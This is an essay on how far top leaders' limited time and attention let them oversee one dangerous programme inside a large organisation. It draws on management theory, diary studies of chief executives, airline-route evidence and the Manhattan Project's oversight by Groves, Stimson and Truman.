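# Span of executive attention: whether top leaders can oversee one high-risk programme within a large organisation

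## Why a leader's attention is limited

Executive attention is the time and thought a top leader gives to a matter, including learning enough detail to question what subordinates say about it. A chief executive, minister or agency head has a few dozen working hours a week for this, whether the organisation employs two hundred people or two hundred thousand. Writers on management have worried about this limit since at least the 1920s, mostly because an overloaded boss holds up everyone else's work. The limit becomes a safety matter when the organisation contains a high-risk programme, a single line of work whose failure could kill people or cause very large harm.

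A health minister might answer to parliament for a ministry that pays for hospitals, bargains with doctors' unions, buys vaccines and runs one laboratory that keeps live samples of a lethal virus. The laboratory has closed for repairs and cannot reopen without her signature. Its director sends her forty pages with a one-page summary that recommends reopening, on a day when she also has a strike, a budget meeting and a television interview. She signs. The law now treats her as the person who decided that the laboratory was safe, though she only trusted the director, who may well deserve it. Page 31 records that the airflow system failed a test and passed a second one. To check the decision herself, she would have had to find that line, ask about it and know enough to judge the answer. To oversee the laboratory, she would have to keep doing this month after month while running everything else.

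The minister could put a senior person in charge of the laboratory, with that one programme as their whole job. That person would read page 31, but the minister would still have to oversee them in the same hours as before.

### What information uses up

The best-known statement of the problem is by Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), he argued that plentiful information makes its recipients' attention scarce. He compared this to the way a growing number of rabbits makes lettuce scarce, so that somebody has to ration it. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the passage. Most of the burden of information likewise falls on the reader. A director's forty-page report takes a minister an hour to read, however long it took to write.

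Simon concluded that a new office or computer system lightens the load on everybody else only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A safety unit that sends the minister a weekly bulletin adds to her reading. If it instead goes through the forty pages for her and sends only the line about the airflow test, it saves her most of an hour, but it also gains the power to choose what she sees. Thinkers50's *Leaders know what matters* quotes Simon as calling attention the chief bottleneck in organisations and adding that it narrows towards the top, so the limit is tightest for people in her position.

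### Counting subordinates

Earlier writers measured a leader's load by span of control, the number of people who report directly to the leader. The usual advice between the wars was to keep it to six or fewer. In 1933 V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, tried to give this advice a mathematical basis in a paper that Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937) reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration*.

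Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. Tom deals with each man alone. He also deals with Dick while Harry is in the room and with Harry while Dick is, and each behaves differently in company. Then he has to allow for what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick. That makes six relationships for two subordinates. In general, n subordinates bring n one-to-one relationships, n(n − 1) between the subordinates themselves, and n(2^(n−1) − 1) involving groups, because each subordinate may turn up with any combination of the others. The total is

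n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

| Subordinates | One to one | Between subordinates | With groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 |

So a fifth subordinate adds a quarter to the boss's capacity to delegate and 127 per cent to the number of relationships.

The number of possible relationships does grow this fast, but most of them never need the executive's attention. Nelson (1966), in *Management Theory and the Economic Size of Organizations*, gave the example of a life insurance company, where the actuary may deal with the controller far more than with the agency director although all three report to the same executive. The burden on the executive depends on how often a relationship needs attention and how much it needs each time. Graicunas partly recognised this. He exempted subordinates whose work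 does not interlock, and cited the British infantry general of the First World War, who had six direct subordinates, three of them in charge of similar brigades with no regular dealings between them.

His upper limit was also an assumption. He assumed that one supervisor could watch at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 with groups, which are the figures for four subordinates, and then concluded that the right maximum was five and most probably four. The paper also repeats a general's story about a politician who took over munitions, let seventeen subchiefs come to him directly and nearly died of overwork. By the formula, that man had more than 1.1 million relationships to look after. The story of his overwork may be true, but it doesn't confirm that figure.

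Large companies did not follow the advice either. Rogers's *Span of Control* (1972) reproduces a 1951 survey by the American Management Association in which more than half the presidents of 100 large companies had nine or more people reporting to them. Ernest Dale, who ran the survey, thought many of these presidents wanted to deal directly with more people to improve communication down the line.

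*The Proverbs of Administration* (Simon, 1946) describes two plans for reorganising the same small health department. One puts a chief inspector and a head nurse between the health officer and the staff, because eleven people are too many to report directly to one official. The other abolishes those two posts, because an extra layer causes delay and red tape. Each plan follows from a respectable principle. Simon complained that proponents of a narrow span had suggested three, five and even eleven as the right number without ever explaining how they arrived at it.

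Having fewer direct reports means adding layers of management, and for a leader with a dangerous programme this trade-off matters more than any particular number of direct reports. Nelson notes that when information passes up through layers, some of it arrives late, some is distorted, by accident or on purpose, and some never arrives. A minister who puts a deputy between herself and eleven directors gains time but may miss information she needs.

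### What a leader gets to notice

A leader's span of attention is how their working time is divided among people, subjects and outside demands. It is a more useful idea here than hours and headcount, which leave out where attention goes. Graicunas used the phrase in the psychologists' narrower sense, for the half-dozen or so items a mind can hold at once. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997), the management scholar William Ocasio argued that what decision-makers do depends on the issues and answers they focus on, that their focus depends on their situation, and that the firm's rules, resources and relationships largely decide which situations they meet.

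"Answers" in this scheme are the ready-made actions available to an organisation, such as proposals, routines and programmes. The director brought the minister an answer, reopening the laboratory, and asked her to sign, but nobody raised the issue of whether the airflow system was reliable. If her standing Monday meeting covers waiting lists, the budget and the press, she will notice trouble in those areas early, but she will notice the laboratory only when a form arrives. Ocasio also borrows from psychology the distinction between controlled attention, which a learner driver uses to change gear, and automatic attention, which the same driver uses a few years later. The minister is likely to give a tenth routine approval only automatic attention.

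Ocasio supports his claim that attention depends on the situation with field experiments on littering by Robert Cialdini and collaborators. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, but they littered least where a single piece of rubbish lay on otherwise clean ground, apparently because it reminded them of the rule against littering. Joseph Bower's study of investment decisions in a large diversified American firm is a closer comparison for a ministry. Managers at the initiating, integrating and corporate levels each defined the situation differently and attended to different issues. An engineering doubt can become a cost estimate at the integrating level and a line in a capital budget at the corporate level, without anyone having hidden it.

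### Who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A minister who has no time to look into a proposal still has the formal authority to approve it, but real authority passes to whoever has the information.

Suppose a laboratory director sends a minister five proposals, and she has time to investigate only one. She approves all five. Her approval of the one she investigated is her own decision, since she would have changed the proposal had she found something better. She knows less than the director about the other four, and any alternative she picked would be a guess that might well turn out worse. So she sensibly accepts the director's recommendations, which means the director has in effect decided those four, although she formally decided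 all five.

The harm from approving proposals unexamined depends on how far the leader's aims agree with the director's. Suppose the director's favourite option would also be hers three times in four. If 48 of a year's sixty proposals go through unexamined, she would have decided 12 of those differently had she looked, but she doesn't know which.

Adding programmes makes the share worse. If she can do four proper checks a month and the laboratory, her only charge, sends four proposals, she can check everything. With five programmes sending four each she checks one in five, and with ten programmes one in ten. Aghion and Tirole get the same result from a leader who chooses how much to check, weighing the gain from one more check against its cost:

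(1 − αe)B = g′(mE)

B is what the leader gains from her preferred option, α measures how good the subordinate's favourite option is for her, e is the chance that the subordinate has found out what the options are worth, m is the number of programmes, and E is the chance that she finds out for herself in any one of them. The right-hand side is the burden of a little more checking, which rises with the total she already does. If subordinates behaved as before, the left-hand side would be fixed, so the total amount of checking, mE, would be too, and doubling the number of programmes would halve the checking each one gets. But subordinates put more work into their own proposals because they know she will seldom overrule them. That raises e, so she has less to gain from checking, and the total falls.

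Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its head is somewhat overloaded, with more subordinates than the head can properly follow. Overload makes it believable that the head won't interfere, and people who expect no interference show initiative. This conclusion applies poorly to a virus laboratory. In their main model, the option a subordinate prefers never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing, so approving a mistake without review loses only some potential profit. They note briefly that if one option would do real damage, a leader who knows nothing can still refuse to sign until the subordinate produces evidence that rules that option out. This takes little of her time, but she must be able to verify the evidence herself and know which damage to ask about.

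A leader could also stop spreading her time evenly. The one-in-ten figure assumes equal treatment, but the same model allows the boss to give all her attention to some subordinates and none to the rest. General Electric did something like this in the 1980s, according to Aghion and Tirole, who draw on the business historian Alfred Chandler. Its head office ran mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and involved itself closely in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus*, a later paper in economic theory, similarly concludes that organisations do best by focusing on a few tasks "at the expense of all others". A programme's danger could be a reason to make it one of those few, but revenue is often a stronger reason.

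Urgency limits a leader's scrutiny much as overload does. Aghion and Tirole argue that the less time there is before a proposal loses its value, the less carefully the boss reviews it. They add that a subordinate whose aims differ from the boss's might gain by submitting late, so lateness could be a reason to review the proposal more closely.

### No time, no information, other priorities

When a leader signs off on a dangerous programme and oversight fails, the signature can have three different explanations. The warning may have been in the leader's papers, but with that week's diary nobody in the position would have had time to read it. The information may never have reached the leader, because someone below softened it, held it back or did not see its importance. Or the leader may have known about the danger and put something else first, such as meeting a launch date, keeping to a budget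 or beating a competitor.

Aghion and Tirole's model allows for subordinates who withhold information as well as leaders who are too busy. Suppose the minister's preferred option is worth 30 to the director, the director's own favourite is worth 100, and the director has a 60 per cent chance of working out which option that favourite is. The director can expect 30 if the minister informs herself and 60 if she doesn't, so the director does better by telling her nothing that would help her look. The remedy is an independent channel, a route by which safety concerns reach the top without passing through the managers responsible for schedule or revenue. It helps much less when a leader has no time to listen. The model also doesn't cover a leader who knows the danger to other people and goes ahead anyway, because it leaves out the interests of outsiders such as the people living near the laboratory.

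Diaries, agendas and meeting lengths are the evidence for a shortage of time. If the board pack ran to hundreds of pages, the item got four minutes and comparable items fared no better, lack of time is a fair explanation. To show that information never reached the leader, an investigator can trace the warning upwards from the person who first wrote it down to the point where someone stopped or reworded it. If the warning did arrive, what happened next shows the leader's other priorities. The evidence may be minutes that record the discussion, a reply, a budget cut that went through regardless, or stop authority (the recognised power to halt or delay a launch, a flight, an operation or a model release) that the leader held but did not use. It also helps to ask what ten more hours would have changed. They would have helped a minister who never reached the warning on page 31, but not one whose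 deputy had removed that page, or one who had read it and still wanted the laboratory open before an election.

These explanations overlap in practice. A leader who never has time to ask about safety teaches subordinates not to mention it, and so receives less information. Leaders also choose much of what fills their diaries, so "I had no time" sometimes means that they put other things first. One way to check is to see whether the leader found time that month for something less urgent. After the event, leaders have reason to say they did not know of the danger, and subordinates have reason to say they warned of it. Documents dated before the event therefore deserve more weight than anyone's recollection.

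Most such papers become public only because something went badly wrong. An inquiry works backwards from the disaster through the decisions that led to it, and nobody examines the diary of an agency head whose equally neglected programme happened to run safely. These cases can therefore show how oversight fails, sometimes hour by hour, but not how often it fails.

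## How chief executives spend their time, and what closer attention changes

Researchers have collected diaries from more than a thousand chief executives. The most detailed come from Porter and Nohria (2018), two Harvard Business School professors. For *How CEOs Manage Time*, they followed 27 chief executives of large companies for 13 weeks each, day and night. Each executive's assistant coded the time by activity in 15-minute blocks, and the executive checked the coding. The companies' annual revenue averaged $13.1 billion (Fortune, 2018).

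These executives worked 62.5 hours a week on average and attended 37 meetings, which took 45 hours, or 72 per cent of their working time. Most meetings lasted an hour or less, BloombergQuint reports, though 17 per cent ran past two hours. That left about 17 hours outside meetings, and most of the executives' periods alone lasted an hour or less, according to Associations Now (2018). Phone calls, reading and written correspondence together took 15 per cent of the week, according to a breakdown reprinted by MGMA, an association for managers of medical practices. A minister with the same habits would spend about nine hours a week on these tasks, and the laboratory director's forty pages would take one of those hours.

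Porter and Nohria also sorted the time by purpose. The executives spent 43 per cent of it on matters they had decided to push forward and 36 per cent reacting to events inside and outside the company. Routine duties such as review meetings, board meetings and earnings calls took 11 per cent. Crises took only 1 per cent on average, so nearly all the reactive time went to ordinary business.

### Hours for one priority

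Forty-three per cent of 62.5 hours is about 27 hours a week. A chief executive who divides that time equally among six priorities can give each about four and a half hours. Six is an assumption, but each priority gets ample time only if the list is very short.

| Equal priorities | Hours a week for each | Share of a 62.5-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9 | 43% |
| 3 | 9.0 | 14% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 7% |
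| 10 | 2.7 | 4% |

If the four and a half hours follow the pattern of the rest of the week, meetings take up a little over three, leaving an hour and a quarter for reading, calls, e-mail and thinking. A senior person who headed the programme full-time and worked the same hours would give it about fourteen times as much time.

A programme gets even four and a half hours only if it is on the executive's agenda, and one that has run quietly for years probably isn't. It will come up in a periodic review, which falls within the 11 per cent of time for routine duties, seven hours a week that also cover the board and the investors. Porter and Nohria thought some executives, especially former chief operating officers, spent too much time on reviews that their direct reports could have run. That is sensible advice for an ordinary division, but for a high-risk programme, the review may be the only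 regular occasion on which the chief executive questions the people who run it.

The executives also spent more time with the direct reports they trusted most. Trust may be the cause of the extra time or the result of it. In either case, a chief executive who finds a programme's head tiresome may give that programme less than its share of time.

All 27 executives came from a Harvard workshop for new chief executives and had agreed to have their lives recorded for three months, so they may be more careful with time than most. IESE (2019), a Spanish business school, dates the tracking to 2006 to 2018. A much larger set of diaries gives similar results. In *CEOs and Firm Performance*, Sadun (2023) describes how she and her collaborators phoned 1,114 chief executives in six countries, or their assistants, every day for one randomly chosen week. The executives worked about 50 hours a week on average,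 with a range from about 20 to nearly 100, and the median executive spent just over half of that time in meetings. If an executive worked 50 hours a week and divided the same 43 per cent of it equally among six priorities, each would get a little over three and a half hours.

### Larger teams and deputies

Graicunas's arithmetic from the 1930s implies that each extra subordinate should overload the boss. *Span of Control and Span of Activity* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2012) examines what happens in practice, using organisation charts and chief executives' diaries from 65 companies. Chief executives with more direct reports spent more time with subordinates, more of it in large meetings, and less time on unplanned activities. Those with a deputy, such as a chief operating officer who runs the company's daily business, spent less time with people inside the company and more in one-to-one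 and unplanned conversations.

Each arrangement has a drawback for someone overseeing a dangerous programme. With a dozen direct reports, the chief executive meets the head of the programme regularly, but with eleven colleagues present and an agenda fixed in advance. An awkward question about a valve or an airflow test is better suited to a one-to-one conversation. A chief operating officer frees the chief executive for such conversations, but adds a layer that news of the programme must pass through.

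These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. *Span of Control and Span of Attention*, a later account of the work by Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, notes that chief executives say they widen their span of control to get more involved in internal operations. If so, the wish to be involved leads to both the larger team and the extra hours. The paper also reports that when the researchers showed executives on a Harvard course the records of their own time, the executives' estimates had been quite different. A leader who tells an inquiry "I kept a close eye on it" may therefore be mistaken, even if sincere.

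### Does the pattern of attention matter?

Sadun and her collaborators used their 1,114 diaries to test whether chief executives' habits are linked to better results. An algorithm reduced the diaries to two typical patterns. In the first, hands-on pattern, the chief executive spends more time with people involved in production and in one-to-one meetings with employees or suppliers. In the second, coordinating pattern, the chief executive spends more time with senior executives and in meetings that bring several departments together. The researchers then scored each chief executive on where they fell between the two.

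A shift of one standard deviation (a typical difference between two executives) towards the coordinating pattern was associated with 7 per cent higher sales, after allowing for the firm's labour, capital and other features. A firm's earlier performance did not predict whether it would appoint a coordinator, and productivity rose gradually and only after the appointment, which suggests that the link does not arise simply because good firms hire coordinators. But chief executives were not randomly assigned to firms, so a board that appoints a coordinator may be changing other things too.

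Sadun's group found that its model fits the data best when some firms need a coordinator and others need the other type of chief executive, and it estimates that 17 per cent of firms end up with the wrong type. In the model, a chief executive is the wrong type if the firm loses output as a result. A company with one hazardous plant among forty ordinary ones might well sell more under a chief executive who seldom talks to anyone from production, and the board would see no reason in its sales figures to worry about the hazardous plant.

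Some evidence also covers how many hours chief executives work. Those at family firms worked 9 per cent fewer hours than others. They were more likely to take time off during popular sports broadcasts, and less likely to keep their usual schedule when snow made the office hard to reach. Differences in hours accounted for 18 per cent of the gap in performance between family firms and the rest. However, Sadun and others found that firms which had given local plant managers more power before the 2008 recession did better than centralised firms in the industries it hit hardest. People close to a problem can respond before headquarters has understood it. Neither finding shows how closely a chief executive should watch a plant, since both concern commercial success.

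### When a firm takes on something new

If headquarters has a fixed amount of attention, we would expect a company that buys plants in a new industry to neglect the plants it already had. Schoar (2002), in *Effects of Corporate Diversification on Productivity*, found a pattern consistent with this in records of individual American factories. After a firm diversified, the plants it had acquired became more productive and its existing plants became less so. The losses outweighed the gains, so the firm's overall productivity fell, even though diversified firms were more productive than single-business firms at any given time.

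The findings suggest that senior managers spent their time on the new plants, but Schoar's data describe factories and do not record managers' schedules. Companies also choose when to diversify, so the comparison is weaker than an experiment. *The Performance of Optimally Diversified Firms* (Gomes and Livdan, 2002) presents a model in which diversifying firms lose productivity even though attention is never scarce. In the model, a firm earns less from each further expansion, and it looks for a second business only once its first has become relatively unproductive. The decline and the diversification therefore have the same cause. The model shows that this selection could produce a loss of plausible size, but it does not establish that selection caused the actual decline.

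A related dispute over share prices is a reason to take selection seriously. Villalonga, in *Research Roundtable Discussion*, a 2003 survey of work on why diversified firms seemed to trade at a discount, notes that many of them already did so before they diversified. One pair of researchers started with a discount of 9 to 13 per cent, but after they corrected for the kind of firm that diversifies, their estimates ranged from no discount to a premium of 30 per cent. More recently, Bet (2024), in *The Productivity Effects Of Corporate Diversification*, estimated a model in which the decision to diversify can affect later productivity, again for American manufacturers. The effect on each productive unit was positive on average but varied widely between units and industries.

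Weakness before the purchase could explain why the old plants do badly, but it doesn't explain as well why the bought plants improve at the same time. Scarce attention explains that improvement better, though fresh capital, better machinery or skill at picking plants about to recover could also explain it. Schoar's result is what one would expect if attention were scarce, but it can't rule out these other explanations.

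### When the plant gets a direct flight

A cleaner test needs a change that makes it easier to give one plant attention but is unrelated to the plant's performance. *Proximity and Investment* (Giroud, 2011) uses new airline routes. In 1985 a manager in Boston visiting a factory in Memphis had to change planes in Atlanta. In 1986 Northwest Airlines opened a hub in Memphis and began flying there direct from Boston, so managers at headquarters could reach the factory much faster.

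Giroud matched airline records to census data on American manufacturing plants from 1977 to 2005 and found 10,533 plants that gained a faster route to headquarters. The average saving was 1 hour 43 minutes each way, a quarter of the journey. He then compared the change at each of these plants with the change over the same years at plants that had no new route, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the Memphis plant invested 10 per cent of its capital stock a year before the flight and 11.5 per cent after it, while the comparison plants went from 10 to 10.6. The general rise accounts for 0.6 points, so the flight gets credit for the other 0.9. In simplified form, the equation is

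y = plant effect + year effect + β × treatment + γ × controls + error

where y is the plant's investment or productivity in a given year, "treatment" is 1 once the faster route exists and 0 before, and β is the effect of the route. The controls include what other plants in the same area did that year, in case Memphis was booming, and what the company's other plants did, in case the company was flush.

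Investment rose by 8 to 9 per cent, or $213,000 to $239,000 a year at an average plant in 1997 dollars. Total factor productivity, which is output after allowing for the labour, capital and materials used, rose by 1.3 to 1.4 per cent. Saving less than an hour of travel each way made no detectable difference, while saving more than two hours raised investment by 15 per cent.

Investment rose six to twelve months after the new route opened, and productivity rose about six months after that. Neither changed before the opening, which makes it less likely that plants had lobbied for the flights because they were already growing. The effect also held for the 2,296 plants whose new route came from a hub opening or an airline merger, which a single factory is unlikely to bring about. It held too when the improvement was on a leg of the trip far from the plant. A plant in Little Rock gained from the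 Boston to Memphis flight although the leg from Memphis to Little Rock had not changed.

The finding most relevant to executive attention is that a new air route raised investment more where headquarters staff were stretched. Giroud divided the number of people at each headquarters by the number of plants they oversaw. Investment rose by about 12 per cent where there were few people per plant, against 6 per cent where there were many. When he allowed for the distances staff had to cover, the gap widened to 13 against 5. This fits a shortage of time well, since an hour saved matters more to people who have none to spare. The measure is rough, because the census could not separate managers from secretaries. It also covers headquarters staff as a whole, and the chief executive may not have been among those who travelled.

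No one recorded what the travellers did on arrival. A direct flight from Boston carries customers and equipment engineers as well as bosses, and Giroud's controls for conditions in Memphis would not capture extra trade between the two cities. The difference between stretched and well-staffed headquarters makes extra trade less likely to explain the whole effect, though it could explain part of it.

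Gains at one plant can also come with losses at others. *Connectivity and Misallocation in Multi-Unit Firms* (Chauvin, Chauvin and Chaves, 2025) summarises a follow-up study by Giroud and a co-author, in which employment rose at the plants with new flights, fell at the company's other plants, and stayed roughly level overall. A minister who starts visiting the laboratory every month should expect a similar decline in the departments she stops visiting.

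### What headquarters does with what it sees

Chauvin and colleagues then repeated the study in Brazil and got the opposite result. They followed 3,938 firms with 10,288 establishments between 2000 and 2017, when air travel there roughly tripled. For each new route, they compared branches whose headquarters were at the other end of the flight with branches in the same city whose headquarters were elsewhere. A direct connection cut a branch's chance of surviving the next year by 12.6 percentage points, from a base of 95 per cent. Surviving branches lost an average of 7.5 per cent of their production and service workers and stayed smaller for years.

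They argue that easier travel lets a firm close a branch in a fairly near market and serve that market from headquarters. Branch survival did fall more close to headquarters. They also argue that local managers at more distant branches had been hiring more people than the work needed, and that visitors from headquarters could now see this. Job losses were larger at the distant branches, which is consistent with this explanation. Both effects were stronger where headquarters had fewer managers per branch, which matches Giroud's finding even though the direction is reversed.

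Attention from the top changes a plant a good deal, but how it changes depends on what the visitors are looking for. An American head office looked for somewhere to invest and found it, while a Brazilian one, on this account, looked for waste. A chief executive who visits a refinery to ask about costs may cut staff without learning that the alarms are unreliable. In the terms of the last section, that would be a failure of priorities despite ample attention.

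### Tools that stand in for a visit

The effect Giroud found shrank over time. A new route raised investment by about 13 per cent before 1986, 10 per cent in the following decade and 5 per cent after 1995. He attributes the decline to e-mail, company networks and video calls, which let headquarters learn about a plant without going there. That is probably part of the explanation, but most of the hub openings were in the 1980s and hub routes saved the most travelling time, so the early routes may also have had a larger effect because they saved more time. The Brazilian flights, all from 2000 onwards, still made a large difference when communication was cheap.

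Software that can read a laboratory's entire file and answer questions about it ought to help an overloaded leader more than e-mail did, since e-mail mostly brought more to read. It could find the failed airflow test on page 31 in seconds, if the minister thought to ask. The diaries don't show how far leaders use AI tools in this way, because Porter and Nohria's end in 2018 and Chauvin's branch data end in 2017, before such assistants existed.

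The tools may be of limited help with oversight, because some of what a visitor learns was never in a document. Economists call this soft information, which only the person who produced it can verify, such as an engineer's unease about a repair that passed its test. A tool that works from the file will miss it, along with anything the director chose to leave out.

Leaders also rarely keep the time they save. If an AI assistant lets a minister check twice as many proposals, and the government then gives her twice as many programmes, each gets the same scrutiny as before. Whether a wider span of control is safe with such tools therefore depends on whether it grows more slowly than the leader's capacity to check. A company that removes a layer of managers because software can now summarise their reports also loses people who might have asked an engineer what was bothering him.

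### Accidents

Little evidence links leaders' crowded diaries to accidents or injuries. The diary studies compare how chief executives spend their time with organisation charts, sales and productivity. Giroud, Schoar, and Chauvin and colleagues studied factories and branches, but they measured investment, output, survival and jobs rather than safety. Productivity gains do not show whether a plant became safer, because total factor productivity would rise in the first year whether the plant replaced a worn-out compressor or stopped shutting down for maintenance.

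Researchers could link Giroud's data on new airline routes to records of workplace injuries, which are common enough to count. This would be a useful test of whether plants get safer when headquarters can reach them more easily, but it would not reliably show whether explosions become rarer. Giroud's plants with new routes supplied about 70,000 plant-years of data, including the years before and after the routes opened. If a disaster strikes a plant once in 10,000 years of operation, that sample would contain about seven. Even if closer attention halved the risk, nobody could distinguish the effect from chance.

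## Two programmes given a full-time head: the atomic bomb and the US Navy's reactors

A chief executive who can spare only four or five hours a week for a dangerous programme can appoint a full-time head. The United States government did this with two nuclear programmes in the 1940s. General Leslie Groves took over the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, in 1942. Hyman Rickover, a navy engineer who later became an admiral, ran the navy's reactor programme from 1949 to 1982. Both men did what their superiors wanted, but those superiors were as busy as before. The superiors' diaries and memoranda show how much of the work they could follow.

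### One officer for the bomb

In the summer of 1942 a committee under Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's chief of wartime research, directed the science of the atomic bomb project, while Colonel James Marshall of the Army's engineers was to build the plants. Nobody had the job of settling disagreements between them, and according to the Nuclear Museum this made it harder to get scarce materials. By September Bush and the Army had agreed that a different officer should oversee the whole project.

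Bush expected to set up a committee first and let it choose that officer. According to a history from Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the Army chose Groves while Bush was still discussing the committee. Groves, who had managed the construction of the Pentagon, started on 17 September. The next day he acquired 1,250 tons of uranium from the Belgian Congo, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Leaders*. On 19 September he signed the order for 60,000 acres in Tennessee that Colonel Marshall's staff had visited several times. According to Sciencemadness' *Groves takes command*, the head of the War Production Board refused him the highest priority rating, but gave way when Groves threatened to tell the president that the project would have to close for lack of the board's support.

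These steps had been delayed because nobody with the authority to act was working on the project full-time, and none of them depended on a scientific discovery. Groves also found that the project was less advanced than he had understood. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* he recalled that the report to Roosevelt had been optimistic and "did not go into details". The president had therefore not been told enough to see how much work remained.

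Groves had authority over the science, the construction and running of the plants, security, intelligence about enemy research, and planning for the bomb's use. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but he kept his Washington office to a few rooms. Colonel Kenneth Nichols managed the plants from Tennessee, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

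The small policy group above Groves included Vice-President Henry Wallace, the secretary of war Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff. According to *Military Policy Committee*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, which draws on Groves's memoir, these three had no time to supervise the work. So on 23 September Stimson and the others agreed to put a Military Policy Committee between themselves and Groves. Groves argued for only three members, because he could keep three people informed and get quick answers from them. Bush chaired the committee, and the other members were a general and an admiral.

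The committee made large technical choices and left Groves to carry them out. On 10 December 1942, according to the National Security Archive's *Military Policy Committee Meeting* (1942), it told him to arrange for a 4,600-unit plant to separate uranium. It also decided to press ahead with the method under development in Chicago, which would need an isolated site near power and water. Unlike Stimson and Marshall, its members knew the subject and could follow the work.

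The committee depended on Groves for much of what it knew. The same minutes record that he and Bush were to revise the draft memorandum to the president, so he helped to write the report on his own work. Stimson also had an independent channel through Bush and James Conant, another senior scientist, who were free to see him whenever they liked. In an interview in the Nuclear Museum's collection, Groves said that they did so only on occasion, and that between himself and Stimson "there was nothing".

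### What Marshall and Stimson could follow

Marshall stopped trying to understand the technical side and concentrated on money and men. The Marshall Foundation's *Marshall and the Manhattan Project* (2018) reproduces an interview in which he told his biographer that he had spent so long with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a dictionary, trying to interpret the project's reports, that he "finally just gave it up". He and Stimson had little way to check Groves except by results. They went to Congress several times for funds they could not explain and asked its members to take their word that the secret was vital, so Congress had no way to check them.

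Stimson, who was 77, was running an army at war on two sides of the world. In February 1945 he admitted in his diary that he had never studied the coming campaign against Japan as he had the war in Europe. On 28 May, three weeks after Germany surrendered, he resolved to make the bomb his "primary occupation" for the next few months and to shed as much routine work as he could. *Four Days in May* (Malloy, 2009) uses the diary to reconstruct the days that followed. For a time, beginning ten weeks before Hiroshima, Stimson was close to being a full-time overseer of the bomb programme.

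By then others had settled much of how the bomb would be used. Los Alamos engineers had been designing it since 1944 so that its blast would do most damage to light buildings, the kind that filled Japanese cities. By that December the head of their ordnance division was asking only which city should come first. A Target Committee of scientists and air force officers chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata on 28 May, the day of Stimson's diary entry. Its members agreed to aim for the centre of each city and ignore the war factories, which were small and scattered around the edges.

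Stimson and Marshall discussed targets the next day without knowing any of this. Marshall suggested hitting a naval base first and then, if necessary, manufacturing areas, after warning the people there to leave. This suggests that the two men thought seriously about the question but were considering a plan their subordinates had already dropped.

### Keeping Kyoto off the list

On the morning of 30 May Stimson sent for Groves and asked to see the target report. Groves had meant to take it to Marshall and said he would rather not show it to Stimson first. By Groves's later account, Stimson replied that on this matter he was "the kingpin" and told him to have the report brought over. Stimson waited while Groves's staff fetched it from across the Potomac, and called Marshall in. He had visited Kyoto, Japan's old capital and cultural centre, in the 1920s. He thought bombing it would damage America's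 standing after the war, and he refused to allow it.

Stimson then had to keep refusing to approve Kyoto as a target, as Groves kept trying to change his mind. On 1 June he told General Henry Arnold, who commanded the air forces, not to bomb the city without his permission. On 2 July the project's staff were still compiling a data sheet on its railways and factories. Stimson finally took the matter to President Truman at the Potsdam conference on 24 July, and Truman agreed with him. The order that went out the next day named Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his blog, Restricted Data, that Nagasaki joined the list only then.

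Stimson was able to do this with little grasp of physics for several reasons. He asked for the report itself instead of waiting for a briefing. He already knew about Kyoto and weighed what he knew differently from Groves's committee, which had counted the city's educated population as an advantage. He could also check compliance easily, because he only had to see whether Kyoto was on the list.

Stimson had much less success with the wider question of killing civilians. At a long meeting on 31 May he insisted that "we could not concentrate on a civilian area", and then accepted Conant's suggestion of a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. Groves, who was in the room, knew that the Target Committee had decided against aiming at factories, but Malloy finds that he did not correct Stimson then or later. The bomber crews eventually chose their own aiming points for the greatest effect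 on the city as a whole. Malloy thinks Stimson also deceived himself, because the idea of a factory target let him believe he was not attacking civilians, and this gave him a reason not to press for details. Asking where in the city the crew would aim would have taken a minute, but Stimson would first have had to suspect that the answer had changed.

### Forty-five minutes with the president

Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945. Stimson mentioned the project to him shortly afterwards but did not press the matter because of "the pressure you have been under", he wrote in his *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945), dated 24 April. Stimson came to the full briefing on 25 April with a three-page memorandum on what the bomb might mean for civilisation, and Groves came with 23 pages on the plants, secrecy, raw materials, money and the plan for using the weapon.

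The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, according to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*. That left less than two minutes a page, with no time for Stimson's memorandum or for questions. More than a decade later, Groves remembered that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." Stimson answered that they could not make the report any shorter because the project was big.

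Truman would have learned more if he had spent more hours on the bomb project, but Groves and Stimson still would not have asked him for anything in particular. Groves wrote in his paper that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Truman never signed an order to use the bomb, and Groves described the president's role as "one of noninterference", as quoted by Wellerstein on Restricted Data. The bomb project would continue unless Truman stopped it, whereas the laboratory minister had to sign a form before the work could continue.

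### What did Truman understand?

On 25 July, the day after the last talk about Kyoto, Truman wrote in his diary that he had told Stimson to use the bomb so that "soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children", and that the target would be "a purely military one". Most of the people in all four cities on the target list were civilians.

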